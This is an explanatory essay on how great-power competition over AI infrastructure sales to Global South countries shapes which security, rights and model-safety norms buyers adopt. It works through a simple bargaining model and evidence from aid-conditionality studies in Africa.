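# How great-power rivalry over AI infrastructure in the Global South affects which safety norms spread

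## How competition between suppliers can change the standards buyers adopt

AI infrastructure includes chips, data centres, cloud services, communication networks and the trained models on which applications run. Most countries of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, buy much of it from abroad. The largest suppliers come from the United States and China, whose governments regard the sales as a source of political influence as well as income. Suppliers often attach rules to what they sell. They may require the buyer to keep a rival's hardware out of its networks, to protect the data it stores, or to test a model before using it. Whether rivalry between suppliers weakens such rules or spreads them is disputed, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

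### Two bids for a data centre

Suppose a government wants a national data centre for its tax, health and police records. An American company offers better chips at a higher price, and the US government helps finance the deal on certain conditions. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes what these should be: alignment with US export controls, security standards for the data centre, and removal of Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems. A Chinese company offers weaker chips at a lower price, with a loan from a state bank. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud providers typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones, according to the article. China's policy banks ask borrowers for few or no economic or political reforms, though they may expect support in foreign policy.

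The cheaper bid also comes with commercial conditions. Chinese financing packages often require the borrower to spend the loan on goods and services from particular Chinese firms, according to the Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*. So far, neither bid includes any rule about when the police may search the records.

Lu and Winter-Levy judged that only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities in mid-2025, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 59 percent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that serve cloud customers. China's strength lay more in what buyers had already installed. The Atlantic Council counted over 750 Chinese telecom and computing projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, worth more than $70 billion. Buyers now have other sellers too. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*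 (Dhanani, 2026) names India and the Gulf states alongside China as expanding what they offer. The European Union competes partly by making rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of the EU, the United States and China as rival "digital empires", each trying to set the rules of the digital economy.

The norms at stake protect different parties. A *supplier-security norm* protects the supplying state, for example by requiring the buyer to keep chips from a rival or exclude the rival's equipment. A *rights norm* protects people from whoever operates the system, through data protection law, a warrant requirement or limits on face recognition. A *model-safety norm* limits the harm an AI model can do, through testing before release, refusal of dangerous requests or reporting of incidents. Lu and Winter-Levy's list consists almost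 entirely of supplier-security norms. Secure data centres also protect citizens from thieves, but not from their own government.

A standard stated in a law or contract is a norm on paper, and it becomes a norm in practice only when somebody enforces it and the operator obeys it. The government in the example could pass a data protection act to close a deal and then never fund the office meant to apply it.

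### What a buyer will accept

A small bargaining model shows how a second bid changes the terms. Let *a* be the value to the buyer of supplier A's offer before any conditions. Let *b* be the value of the best offer the buyer can take instead, its *outside option*. A now makes the sale depend on the buyer adopting some rule, a practice that writers on aid call *conditionality*, and the rule costs the buyer *c*. The buyer accepts only if

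*a* − *c* ≥ *b*.

A's conditions can therefore reduce the value of its offer to the buyer by at most *a* − *b*. If *a* is 100 and the buyer has no rival offer or other way of getting a data centre, *b* is zero and the conditions can reduce the value by up to 100, at which point the buyer gains nothing from the deal. A rival offer worth 70 without conditions lowers that limit to 30. If the rival attaches the same condition, and this reduces the value of its offer by 40, the rival's offer is worth only 30 and A's limit rises to 70.

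The units are arbitrary, but the gap between the two offers limits how demanding a condition the buyer will accept from A. If the rival improves its chips or cuts its price until its offer is worth 90, A's advantage shrinks from 30 to 10, even though A's own product is as good as before.

The same 30 has to cover all of A's conditions. Suppose that excluding the rival's equipment would cost the buyer 25 and requiring warrants for police searches would cost it 20. Together these come to 45, so A can get only one of them, and if it cares most about its own security, it will presumably drop the warrant rule. Rivalry could therefore preserve supplier-security norms while eliminating rights norms, and a simple count of conditions would not show the difference.

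The case in which both suppliers attach the condition is fragile. If the condition lowers the value of each offer to the buyer by 40, A's offer is worth 60 and the rival's is worth 30, so A makes the sale. But the rival can win by dropping the condition, which raises the value of its offer back to 70. A shared standard that lowers the value of each offer by more than 30 survives only if something stops the rival from dropping it.

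The Atlantic Council reports that many countries have few alternatives to Chinese AI services, and that policymakers describe working with China as unavoidable. For such a buyer, the Chinese supplier is A and *b* is close to zero, so an American bid would loosen Chinese terms.

Suppliers can also pay the buyer more, or threaten it. If A adds a subsidy *s* and can inflict a penalty *p* on a buyer who chooses the rival, the buyer accepts A's condition when *a* + *s* − *c* ≥ *b* − *p*. If A's offer is worth 100, the condition lowers its value to the buyer by 40, and the rival's offer is worth 70, then *s* and *p* must add up to at least 10. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) develops this idea into a full model. Two great powers simultaneously announce payments and trade threats. A smaller country then chooses a point on a line between them, weighing what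 it stands to gain or lose against its distance from the position it would have taken if left alone. Alignment is therefore a matter of degree, rather than the yes-or-no choice of the simple model, and a payment moves the country slightly toward the power that offers it.

In this model, payments are largest when the two powers are about equally strong. Where one dominates, a bid by the other isn't worth the cost, and the country gets little from either. Meyer and Wesseler found the same pattern in Cold War data, though doubling a country's aid shifted its voting at the United Nations by only about 2.5 percent of a standard deviation. They also simulated the closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. In the simulation, China cut its own aid to most countries because it could buy alignment more cheaply without a competing bidder. A recipient country therefore has reason to want both powers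 to keep bidding, whichever it prefers. However, UN votes are a poor guide to domestic standards, because a government can take money from both sides and vote as one of them likes without changing its surveillance law.

### Why a rival makes it harder to walk away

When a supplier makes a safety rule a condition of sale, it is threatening not to sell if the buyer refuses. Suppose that selling without the rule would leave supplier A and its government worse off by 10, because the buyer might misuse the system and embarrass the government. With no rival, walking away would leave them no worse off, so A would rather walk away than drop the rule, and the buyer knows it. Now suppose that a rival would take the lost sale, and that A's government counts the lost influence as a loss of 25. Selling without the rule (−10) is now better for A's side than walking away (−25). The buyer can work this out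 too, so it refuses the rule and waits for A to drop it.

This effect is separate from the shrinking gap between offers. The buyer may now hold out against a condition that would mean a loss of only 5, although it would have accepted a loss of up to 30 from a supplier able to commit itself. Corwin (2023), in *Foreign aid and human rights under renewed great power competition*, describes the same problem among aid donors, where one donor's threat to cut aid over human rights becomes less effective once another is willing to replace the money. An offer without political conditions can still have drawbacks, and for Chinese finance Corwin lists higher interest rates, demands for diplomatic support and backlash at home. A careful estimate of *b* would subtract these.

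Aid data offer some evidence that suppliers value a country more when a rival is active there. In *Contesting Influence*, Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro (2026) compared Chinese and American aid commitments from 2000 to 2019. In their baseline estimate, a 1 percent increase in Chinese aid to a country is associated with a 0.33 percent increase in American aid. The response is stronger where the United States has close political or commercial ties, and in years when the two powers disagree more. This pattern fits a contest for influence, but Caiazzo et al. concede that some of it could reflect both powers reacting to the same needs, such as reconstruction after a war.

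Corwin's results are less alarming. Corwin studied 85 aid recipients that signed agreements between 2013 and 2018 under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure finance, and found no sign that rich donors raised their economic aid to keep influence. The donors did give more aid for governance, mainly to recipients with high levels of state violence. The other study measures American money against Chinese money, while Corwin's measures how rich donors as a group responded to a public signing, so both findings can be true. Corwin reads the governance aid as a substitute for threats. The equivalent for data centres would be a supplier that offers to train the staff of a data protection office instead of attaching conditions to the sale, which would still require the government's consent.

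A power may also bid without meaning to win. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models two sides bidding for a third country's cooperation over sanctions on Russian oil. Neither side can credibly promise so much that it would be worse off than if the third country had stayed neutral, and the third country can refuse both. When Morgan and Xia fit the model to the oil trade, the sanctioning side prefers to push up Russia's bid and then lose, so that Russia bears the cost. This is only an analogy, since tariffs on crude oil are very different from data centres, but it suggests a possibility that the simple model leaves out. An American offer might mainly get the buyer a better price from China, without changing any standard.

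### Conditions the buyer wants, and who the buyer is

Some conditions make an offer more attractive to the buyer. If a supplier promises to store records inside the country, and the government values that at 15, then *c* is −15 and an offer worth 90 becomes worth 105, which beats A's 100. A then has to match the promise or lose the sale, so competition spreads the rule. Lu and Winter-Levy write that many governments in the Global South have pushed for data centres on their own soil, both to ensure privacy and to keep control of their digital systems, and that Chinese firms may be more willing than American ones to build them.

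Greater control over data does not always bring greater privacy. Local storage makes records harder for a foreign government to reach but easier for the domestic police to reach. Whether this is a gain for the buyer depends on whose interests count as the buyer's.

Two political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, built that distinction into the theory of aid. Their *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007) treats aid as a trade between two leaders who each want to stay in office as long as possible. The donor gives aid, and the recipient makes a policy concession in return. Each leader answers to a *selectorate*, the people with some say in who rules, and more immediately to a *winning coalition*, the part of the selectorate whose support the leader cannot do without. Leaders are likely to give aid when they depend on a large coalition drawn from a relatively small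 selectorate and can get a valuable concession for the money.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2009 follow-up, *A Political Economy of Aid*, trading aid for policy concessions benefits both leaders and harms the recipient's citizens but not the donor's. Leaders are more willing to concede when they can easily compensate their supporters for the concession. A ruler who answers to a few hundred officers can pay them out of the aid itself, which is harder for a ruler who answers to several million voters.

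The simple model goes wrong by using a single *c* for both the leader and the rest of the country. Suppose a warrant rule would leave the leader 40 worse off and everybody else 60 better off. A sole supplier with 100 to offer could insist on the rule and still leave the country better off. Once a rival offers 70 without the rule, the leader turns the rule down, because accepting it would leave the leader with at most 60. But a clause that gives the supplier access to citizens' medical records may not harm the leader, so it can pass whether or not there is a rival.

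Competition between suppliers could also benefit citizens. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, the concession itself is part of what harms citizens, because the leader gives up a policy they preferred in return for money they may never see. A rival offer that lets the leader refuse the concession could therefore help them. Whether competition does more good than harm depends on what the supplier demands in return, especially whether it ever asked for a rights norm.

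### Norms that arrive without a bargain

Buyers may adopt a standard by buying a product that has it built in. Engineers decide how long a system keeps its logs, who can open them and which requests a model refuses, and buyers who never consider these choices get the defaults. Lu and Winter-Levy give this as one reason to export American technology, because they say US technical standards in overseas systems would give the US government a voice when other states write rules on privacy and model safety. They also argue that Chinese infrastructure will be hard to displace once installed, especially if new data centres must use Chinese standards that foreign competitors would struggle to meet.

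Defaults last because replacing a system is expensive, a point the Atlantic Council makes about Chinese firms that supply every layer of a country's network. In the model, a switching cost of 50 reduces the value of a rival offer from 70 to 20, so the installed supplier can impose conditions costing up to 80 instead of 30. A supplier may therefore face fierce competition for the first sale but almost none when the contract comes up for renewal. A cloud provider has further leverage because it can restrict a customer's computing power at any time.

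A large market's safety rules can spread to other countries through the companies that supply both. The political scientist David Vogel coined "trading up" for cases where firms adopt a big market's strict rules in order to sell there, and those rules then spread to places with laxer ones. Bradford's "Brussels effect" is the version in which European Union rules spread without the EU having to ask other countries to adopt them. A company that must meet European rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than to make several, so a buyer in Nairobi gets the European safeguard even though no local law requires it. This argument applies only when it is hard to make different versions of a product for different buyers. Software companies can often turn off a safeguard for a single customer at little cost, in which case they don't have this reason to leave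 it on.

Large markets can also lower standards. Abiri argues that since 2022 governments and AI companies have used the fear of losing a race to justify dismantling safety oversight, and that the US government has pressed its allies to do the same. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it fails even as security policy, because the lead it produces does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri's argument is about the competing powers, but buyers can be affected too. If a supplier's home government stops requiring tests before release, a buyer that relied on those tests loses them without having agreed to the change.

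Governments also copy one another. A ministry drafting its first AI law may take a neighbour's text because it is short of lawyers, or because its officials trained in the country that wrote it. The Atlantic Council describes Chinese academic exchanges, training programmes and media forums across the Global South that promote Beijing's broader aims. A government can copy rules without buying anything, and rivalry encourages this by giving each power a reason to pay for training. Copying probably spreads written rules more readily than it changes practice, since it is much easier to copy a law than a working regulator.

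The remaining possibility is that suppliers agree among themselves, and so prevent the undercutting that makes a shared condition fragile. Williams, in *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*, offers a way to think about when they would. Two donors, *i* and *j*, divide their budgets between two countries. What donor *i* achieves in country *x* is

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* + *η* *x<sub>j</sub>*,

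where *x<sub>i</sub>* is its own aid there, *x<sub>j</sub>* is the other donor's, and *η* lies between −1 and 1. If *η* is negative the goals are rival: *j*'s aid undoes some of *i*'s work, and *i* gives more where *j* gives more. If *η* is positive the goals are shared, *j*'s aid does part of *i*'s work, and *i* can hold back.

Applied to norms, Williams's model would make *η* negative for most supplier-security norms, since each side wants the other's equipment out. For some model-safety norms *η* is plausibly positive, because neither power gains if a model running in a third country helps somebody make a pathogen. Agreement therefore looks likelier on model safety, but when *η* is positive, each supplier is also tempted to leave the expensive part to the other. Williams also shows that the best arrangement for the two donors together can leave one of them worse off than if both had acted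 alone, and that donor has no reason to sign. Williams calls the general difficulty "elusive collusion" in Democracy Paradox's *Can Washington and China Cooperate in Foreign Aid?* (2023). *Why Donors of Foreign Aid Do Not Coordinate* (Fuchs, Nunnenkamp and Öhler, 2013) blames competition for export markets and political support, and suppliers of AI infrastructure compete for both.

### Telling the explanations apart

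If competition gives buyers bargaining power, a supplier should relax its conditions when a rival offer appears and tighten them when the rival leaves. The same supplier should also demand more from buyers with no alternative. Simply comparing countries with and without a rival supplier will not settle this, because suppliers choose where to compete. Caiazzo and colleagues address the same problem in research on aid by using swings in China's output of steel, cement and other industrial inputs, which change how much China lends abroad for reasons that have little to do with any one borrower. They also give more weight to countries that do not recognise Taiwan. A sudden chip shortage or a new export control might serve the same purpose in studies of AI infrastructure.

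Researchers need to know what suppliers asked for, as well as what the final contract says, to tell whether competition changed the standards a buyer adopted. A contract may lack a privacy clause because competition from a rival forced the supplier to drop it, or because the supplier never asked for one. Early drafts, loan terms and officials' accounts of the talks can show which happened. If the government itself wanted the rule, it should appear in the call for bids, before any supplier has made an offer.

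A standard built into equipment should be much the same whether the buyer is strong or weak, and should change when the equipment does. Under the Brussels effect, the safeguard should appear in the products of firms that also sell in Europe but not in those of other firms, whatever local law requires. When a country copies another's law, its statutes repeat some of the original wording, sometimes including provisions for institutions the copying country does not have. If suppliers have made an agreement, several of them should change their terms at about the same time, and a buyer who then threatens to go elsewhere should get no better offer.

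The records useful for studying norms in practice are harder to get. They include the regulator's budget, access logs from the police database, and the number of warrant applications that judges refused.

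## Aid conditions in Cold War Africa and after China became a lender

Western donors attached conditions to aid long before anyone sold AI systems abroad, and two events in Africa help test how rivalry affects such conditions. Around 1990 the Soviet Union stopped competing with the West for African allies, and in the 2000s China became a large lender on the continent. The bargaining model implies that a rival makes it harder for a donor to withdraw, so Western conditions should have worked better after the Soviet Union left and worse after China arrived. The record loosely fits that prediction, but the effects are mostly small, and rivalry is only one of the reasons donors fail to enforce their conditions.

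### The Soviet withdrawal

During the Cold War, a Western donor that cut off an African ally risked losing it to the other side. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argued that this made threats to cut aid over a lack of democratic reform hard to believe. After the Soviet Union collapsed, donors had less to lose by carrying out such threats, so aid should have done more to promote democracy.

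Dunning tested this by reanalysing a study by Arthur Goldsmith, which found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. The effect was limited to the years after the Cold War, and it was very small. According to Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Goldsmith concluded that aid would have to reach 90 percent of a country's GDP to make a substantial difference. So the end of the rivalry seems to have increased aid's effect on democracy, but only from no measurable effect to a slight one.

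Aid's effect on economic policy changed in a similar way. Bearce and Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, found that countries receiving more aid reformed their economies more and grew faster, but only after 1990. Much like Dunning, they argue that Western governments could credibly threaten to cut off aid once they had less strategic benefit to lose.

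In *Aid Is Not Oil*, which covers 1973 to 2010, Bermeo (2015) found that aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War, but not afterwards. Dunning found no effect in the earlier period, where Bermeo found a harmful one, but in both studies aid appears better for democracy after the Soviet exit. However, Bermeo also found that autocracies that remained strategically important to donors could still use aid to hold off political change, which suggests that donors' reluctance to cut off valued allies outlasted the Soviet Union.

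The withdrawal is close to a natural experiment because no African government caused the Soviet collapse. This comparison therefore avoids the usual problem that rivals choose where to compete. But the withdrawal was a single event that reached every country at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 1990 could have produced the same break.

Mkandawire (2010) names three developments that left African governments in a weak position with donors: falling export prices and the debts that followed, the loss of private lending after Mexico's debt crisis in the early 1980s, and the end of the Cold War, after which they could no longer play one donor off against another. All three left these governments with fewer alternatives, but only the last involved a rival power. The debt and credit troubles began years before 1990, so on their own they don't explain a break at that date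 well. They may still have made the Soviet exit matter more than it would have for richer countries.

Donors also began to monitor their aid more closely. Gibson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Did aid promote democracy* that this monitoring, especially of technical assistance, reduced what African leaders could spend on keeping supporters loyal. With few other sources of patronage, the leaders had to concede political rights to their opponents. On this account, donors did not need to make aid conditional on democracy. The two explanations are hard to separate, since donors may have felt free to monitor aid more closely because they no longer feared losing an ally.

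### Conditions on paper and penalties in practice

Soviet competition did not stop Western lenders from attaching conditions to their loans. Hernandez (2015), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, counted the conditions on loans in Africa from the World Bank, the largest international development lender there. The average rose from 6.5 per loan in 1980 to a peak of 36.5 in 1988, before the Cold War ended. That year, the Bank attached 51 conditions to a $70 million loan to the Republic of the Congo, then a self-declared Marxist-Leninist state. So if the rivalry affected conditions in those years, it must have been mainly by changing how seriously lenders enforced them.

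Stone studied how the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, enforces its loan conditions. The IMF pays in instalments and usually suspends payment automatically when a borrower misses its targets. IMF researchers found that 70 percent of programmes in the 1990s stopped for non-compliance at some point. Politics affects when payments resume, because the Executive Board, where the main donor countries have the most influence, must approve any resumption and can soften the conditions first. Stone therefore measured how long suspensions lasted, using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000.

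One theory blames weak enforcement on the IMF's staff, who justify their budget by lending and have little reason to refuse anyone. If they were the only cause, enforcement would be strictest in the countries that the big shareholders watch most closely. Stone suspected that the shareholders themselves weaken enforcement. They want conditions to work in general but may want to protect a friendly government in a particular case, which would make enforcement weakest in the countries they care about most.

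The results support Stone. The expected suspension fell from almost 24 months for countries at the bottom of the scale of American aid to less than six for those at the top. Membership in the CFA franc zone, a currency area whose money France guarantees, shortened it by almost 17 months. Membership in the Commonwealth shortened it by about a year, though that estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from two weeks to two years. The economic variables formally used to judge whether a country is complying did not help explain how long it waited.

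Favoured governments also broke their agreements sooner. Stone estimated that a country with no American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. One would expect this if borrowers knew that their patrons would help them, because a short penalty is a weak deterrent.

Better economic policy does not seem to explain why members of the CFA zone and the Commonwealth had shorter suspensions. Stone pointed out that countries with better policy should also have gone longer without a suspension, and these members did not.

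All of Stone's data come from after the Soviet exit, when the United States, France and Britain still protected borrowers from the IMF even though no rival superpower was ready to replace them as patrons. Stone gives the example of Pakistan, which lost access to IMF money after testing a nuclear weapon and regained it in 2001 by agreeing to help the United States against the Taliban, although its economic management was poor throughout. A patron may also relax its conditions to keep an airbase, a peacekeeping mission or a vote, even without a rival. The end of a rivalry may therefore improve enforcement for most buyers while leaving those most useful to the patron as free as before to ignore the conditions.

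### Egypt with and without a rival lender

Egypt was the extreme case in Stone's data. In the early 1990s it received about $2 billion a year in American aid, while the average African country received $32 million. It used its special role in Middle Eastern politics to win extraordinary debt relief and was virtually immune from IMF conditions. Under Dunning's argument, a Cold War ally should have faced tougher terms once the Soviet Union was gone. Egypt didn't, presumably because its value to the United States had never depended only on the Soviet Union.

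Two decades later Egypt had other funders. After President Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, the government agreed a $3 billion credit with the IMF and the World Bank to cover a budget shortfall. The main conditions were more transparent public finances and better-targeted subsidies. According to Hernandez, Egypt rejected the credit, Qatar and Saudi Arabia then offered a $1 billion grant with no conditions, and Egypt accepted it.

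In Hernandez's account, the offer of $1 billion without conditions came after Egypt had refused the $3 billion with them, so the competing offer may not explain the refusal. Egypt may have expected the offer, or it may have turned down the credit for domestic reasons and been lucky. The two sums are also closer than they look, because a grant does not have to be repaid. Egypt's record does show that a government can escape conditions through a patron's protection in one decade and through a competing offer in another. Researchers who look only for competing offers will miss the cases of protection.

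### What happened when China began to lend

Writers on Chinese lending often cite Angola. When its civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank planned to help pay for reconstruction in return for freer markets, more transparency and an end to pledging oil as security for short-term loans. Angola gradually liberalised its markets but made little progress on transparency. In 2003 it agreed to borrow $2 billion from China instead, repayable over 17 years. This let Angola avoid the transparency condition, and the loan was secured on oil, the kind of guarantee the other lenders had wanted to end. By 2010 Chinese commitments had reached about $14.5 billion.

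Western lenders could sometimes enforce their conditions despite a Chinese offer. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a deal worth $9.2 billion, at least 90 percent of its GDP, in which Chinese companies would build infrastructure in exchange for minerals. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors. Hernandez reports that the government reduced the loan to $3 billion and dropped the mining assets as collateral. China was not offering to replace the debt relief, so Western lenders could insist on a condition that Angola had been able to ignore.

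Hernandez looked for a general pattern in the average number of conditions per World Bank project, measured for each year from 1980 to 2013 in 54 African countries, though figures for Chinese aid begin only in 2000. The analysis controlled for the size and scope of the loans, the borrower's income, debts and UN votes, and anything fixed for a country or common to all countries in a year. An increase of one log point in Chinese aid, or about 2.7 times as much aid, was associated with 16 percent fewer conditions the following year. Doubling Chinese aid would correspond to about 11 percent fewer, or roughly two conditions out of twenty.

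The abstract of the 2017 published version describes the effect as 15 percent fewer conditions "for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid". At that rate, ten such increases would remove about four fifths of all conditions. But the working paper measures aid on a logarithmic scale, so the more modest reading is almost certainly right.

Even the modest estimate is fragile. It loses statistical significance in a version of the analysis that keeps Chinese aid as the only donor variable but uses fewer controls. The figures on Chinese aid come from media reports because China publishes no full accounts. The effect appears in poor countries but not in middle-income ones, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain harder. For the years after 2000, the same method implies that a small increase in French aid goes with 219 percent more conditions. This is implausibly large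 and casts doubt on the other coefficients.

The estimate may also miss part of the effect. Angola drops out of the analysis because the World Bank's database has no conditions for it. More generally, the estimate covers only borrowers that kept dealing with the Bank. It leaves out any government that used its outside option in the strongest way, by turning the Bank down altogether, because that government signed no agreement with conditions to count.

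Later studies disagree about whether Chinese aid affects the World Bank's conditions. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, extended the comparison to 132 countries and separated prior actions, which a borrower must carry out to get the money, from benchmarks, which only track progress. Maroof concluded that China is challenging the way the Bank provides aid, particularly to African countries. But McLean reports in *Negotiating over Transparency* that Clarke and Dolan found Chinese aid has no effect on how strict the Bank's conditions are. The evidence that Chinese aid affects the total number of conditions is therefore suggestive at best.

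### Which conditions borrowers avoided

McLean argues that conditions should not all be counted together, because governments dislike some more than others. An authoritarian ruler may find a condition on energy efficiency expensive, but a condition that exposes public spending to scrutiny threatens the ruler's hold on power. A government with limited bargaining power should use it against the second kind. McLean therefore sorted the prior actions in 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017 by subject. The politically sensitive ones concerned the rule of law, public administration and public sector management. One required the borrower to adopt a budget transparency code and submit it to its national assembly.

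McLean also examined whether the Bank would believe a borrower that hinted at going to China, using the borrower's United Nations votes and its number of Chinese-funded projects as signs of how real that alternative was. Pakistan could make the hint credibly because it voted much as China did and had 280 Chinese-funded projects between 2000 and 2017. Argentina had a very different voting record and 67 projects by 2017, so its hint would not have been credible.

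Borrowers closer to China accepted fewer conditions overall and fewer of the sensitive ones. A country that moved one standard deviation away from China's voting record accepted 1.1 more conditions on public administration, a large change given that projects with any such conditions had 2.1 on average. Countries with more Chinese projects also accepted fewer conditions, but this relationship was weaker, and for the rule of law it was not statistically significant. Conditions on other subjects did not vary with closeness to China.

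Those last results could explain why studies of the total number of conditions disagree. If a borrower uses the option of Chinese loans to get one transparency clause removed but not the other ten clauses, the total barely changes. The missing clause is still the important one for safety norms, because of all the Bank's conditions, budget transparency and accountable judges come closest to the rights norms that might restrain a government using a surveillance system.

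Another explanation for the pattern is that a government that is becoming more authoritarian may, for its own reasons, start both voting with China and resisting outside scrutiny. McLean's main analysis includes a measure of liberal democracy, which should account for some of this but perhaps not all. UN votes are also at best an indirect sign of what was said in a loan negotiation.

Borrowers that voted with the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, also received fewer conditions. This effect was about as large as the one for China, so China alone is not to blame for weaker conditions. McLean takes the American effect as a sign that the Bank's staff treat American allies gently, which agrees with what Stone found at the IMF. Countries far from both powers faced the most conditions.

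The Bank also changed what it pays for. McLean cites Zeitz among the researchers who find that competition with China has led established donors to change their approach. The Bank has given a larger share of infrastructure-heavy projects to countries that receive more Chinese aid, rather than responding to Chinese roads and dams by specialising in schools, health and better government. This may leave less room for work on courts and audits, even where the conditions in each contract stay the same.

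Competition has also helped spread existing lending standards. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, has largely aligned its standards with those of the older development banks. So a lender led by China does not always undercut its rivals' rules, and the way Chinese state banks lend on their own does not reliably predict how a multilateral bank led by China will lend.

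### Whether the conditions did any good

Losing a condition matters less if the lender would not have enforced it. Hernandez cites Svensson's study of about 200 World Bank adjustment programmes, in which the Bank paid whether or not the borrower had complied. Kilby found that the Bank did pay less to countries that broke its conditions, but only if they were not political allies of the United States. If the Bank was going to pay anyway, a borrower that used Chinese aid to get rid of two conditions gained little in practice.

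Compliance can fall further when governments can borrow elsewhere. McLean cites work by Li and by Watkins for the view that Chinese aid gives governments less reason to comply with Western conditions. If so, comparing the text of agreements understates the effect of competition, because a government can accept the same clauses as before but take them less seriously. The World Bank may also have become more lenient in its evaluations. Its projects in the countries that founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank have systematically received better evaluations since that bank opened.

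Prior actions are harder to evade, because the government must act before the Bank's board approves the loan. They can guarantee that a parliament passes a transparency code, but not that a ministry publishes honest accounts three years later, when the money is spent. McLean notes that borrowers are more likely to carry out a reform they expect to attract foreign investors, since they then have their own reason to keep it going.

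Many conditions were also bad candidates for a safety norm. World Bank and IMF programmes typically asked for spending cuts, devaluation, privatisation and freer trade. A $150 million World Bank loan to Algeria in 1995 came with 77 conditions. The political scientist James Vreeland found that IMF programmes reduced growth and shifted income away from the poor. Stone instead attributes the poor results to weak enforcement, but if Vreeland is right, a rival lender that helped governments escape those programmes benefited their citizens. Some conditions served the shareholders' trade interests. Hernandez cites evidence that Germany used its influence at the World Bank to add conditions on trade liberalisation, while the United States used its influence to remove them to protect American producers.

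A falling count might therefore reflect better judgement at the Bank. The average in Africa was down to 7.6 conditions per loan by 2013, about a fifth of the 1988 peak. In 2005 the Bank replaced its adjustment loans with lending that was less focused on the short term, and the average in McLean's worldwide data continued to fall, from 12 to 8 over the following decade. None of this required competition from China. But a general reduction in conditions would not explain why countries close to China, in particular, had fewer conditions on public administration while the rest remained. On this point McLean's evidence is stronger than Hernandez's, even though it covers a shorter period.

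The democratic gains of the 1990s may also be overstated. Donors can see whether a country has held an election, and a president who needs their money can hold one while keeping control of the police, the courts and the broadcaster. Measures of democracy based on formal institutions will record some of this as progress. Stone counted 71 coup attempts in Africa between 1990 and 2000, of which 25 succeeded, so the new institutions were often insecure. Mkandawire adds that lenders' economic conditions restricted elected governments' choices, producing what he calls "democracy deficits". A country could therefore hold a competitive election that decided much less than it was supposed to. Dunning's small effect may be even smaller if measured by how people were governed.

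Lenders may affect political norms without setting conditions. *China and the World Bank*, a working paper from the research group AidData, compared places within African countries that received aid from one or the other. Neither kind of aid increased outright conflict or protest, and both reduced outright government attacks on civilians. However, Chinese aid was associated with more government repression and greater acceptance of authoritarian norms, while World Bank projects strengthened democratic values. If that is right, removing conditions from a contract would not remove all of a lender's influence on norms, because people also seem to respond to the projects themselves.

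### From loans to equipment

Stone's finding about patrons should carry over to technology most easily. A supplier's government will be least willing to punish the buyers it most wants to keep, and those buyers will learn to ignore its conditions. Equipment sales add another pressure against enforcement, because the supplying company loses revenue whenever its government holds up a sale. If American officials require buyers to protect their citizens' data, enforcement is likely to be weakest in countries that also host an American base or buy a great many American chips.

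Suppliers of AI infrastructure will probably have less leverage than aid donors had. By 2000, development assistance exceeded 10 percent of GDP in the average African country, according to Stone, and much of it was a gift. Few governments will depend that heavily on a data centre, and a buyer that pays close to full price gains less from the deal, so it will accept fewer conditions. Subsidised finance narrows this difference because the buyer also gets a loan on good terms.

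Loans and equipment sales also differ in timing. A lender that pays in instalments can stop paying when the borrower breaks a promise, and Stone could measure enforcement by counting the months in which payments were suspended. A supplier that has delivered a camera network and been paid has no next instalment to withhold. It would do better to follow the Bank's model of prior actions and require a privacy law to be in force before the equipment ships, though such a law may go unused.

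Cloud services and software updates do give the supplier continuing leverage, but it may be too strong to use. The IMF could suspend a payment for six months over a missed budget target. Shutting down the computers that run a country's hospitals and tax office because its police searched records without a warrant would hurt the people the rule was meant to protect. The government would probably not believe such a threat either. Smaller penalties, such as withholding new features or refusing to expand the system, are more plausible.

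Equipment is easier to monitor for abuse than money. A government can move aid between budgets, so a donor that wants to prevent abuse has to ask about the government's finances as a whole. A police database can't be redirected this way, and its supplier can build in a record of every search. The record only helps if someone outside the police is allowed to read it, and a buyer may reasonably object to giving a foreign company that access.

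The two African tests also rest on the assumption that clients lose their alternative when a rival leaves. When the Soviet Union stopped giving aid, its former clients soon needed money from elsewhere. But a departing supplier of networks or surveillance systems leaves its equipment behind, and if the buyer can keep it running, the remaining suppliers may wait years before they can set any conditions.

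## How rival exporters of nuclear reactors agreed on safeguards

Like a camera network, a nuclear reactor stays with the buyer after the sale, and a seller that regrets the terms can do little to change them. In the 1970s the main reactor exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on conditions that all of them would attach to their sales. Suppliers can apparently agree on minimum standards even when their governments are enemies. But these exporters came together only after a nuclear explosion, and their standards stayed low for another 17 years.

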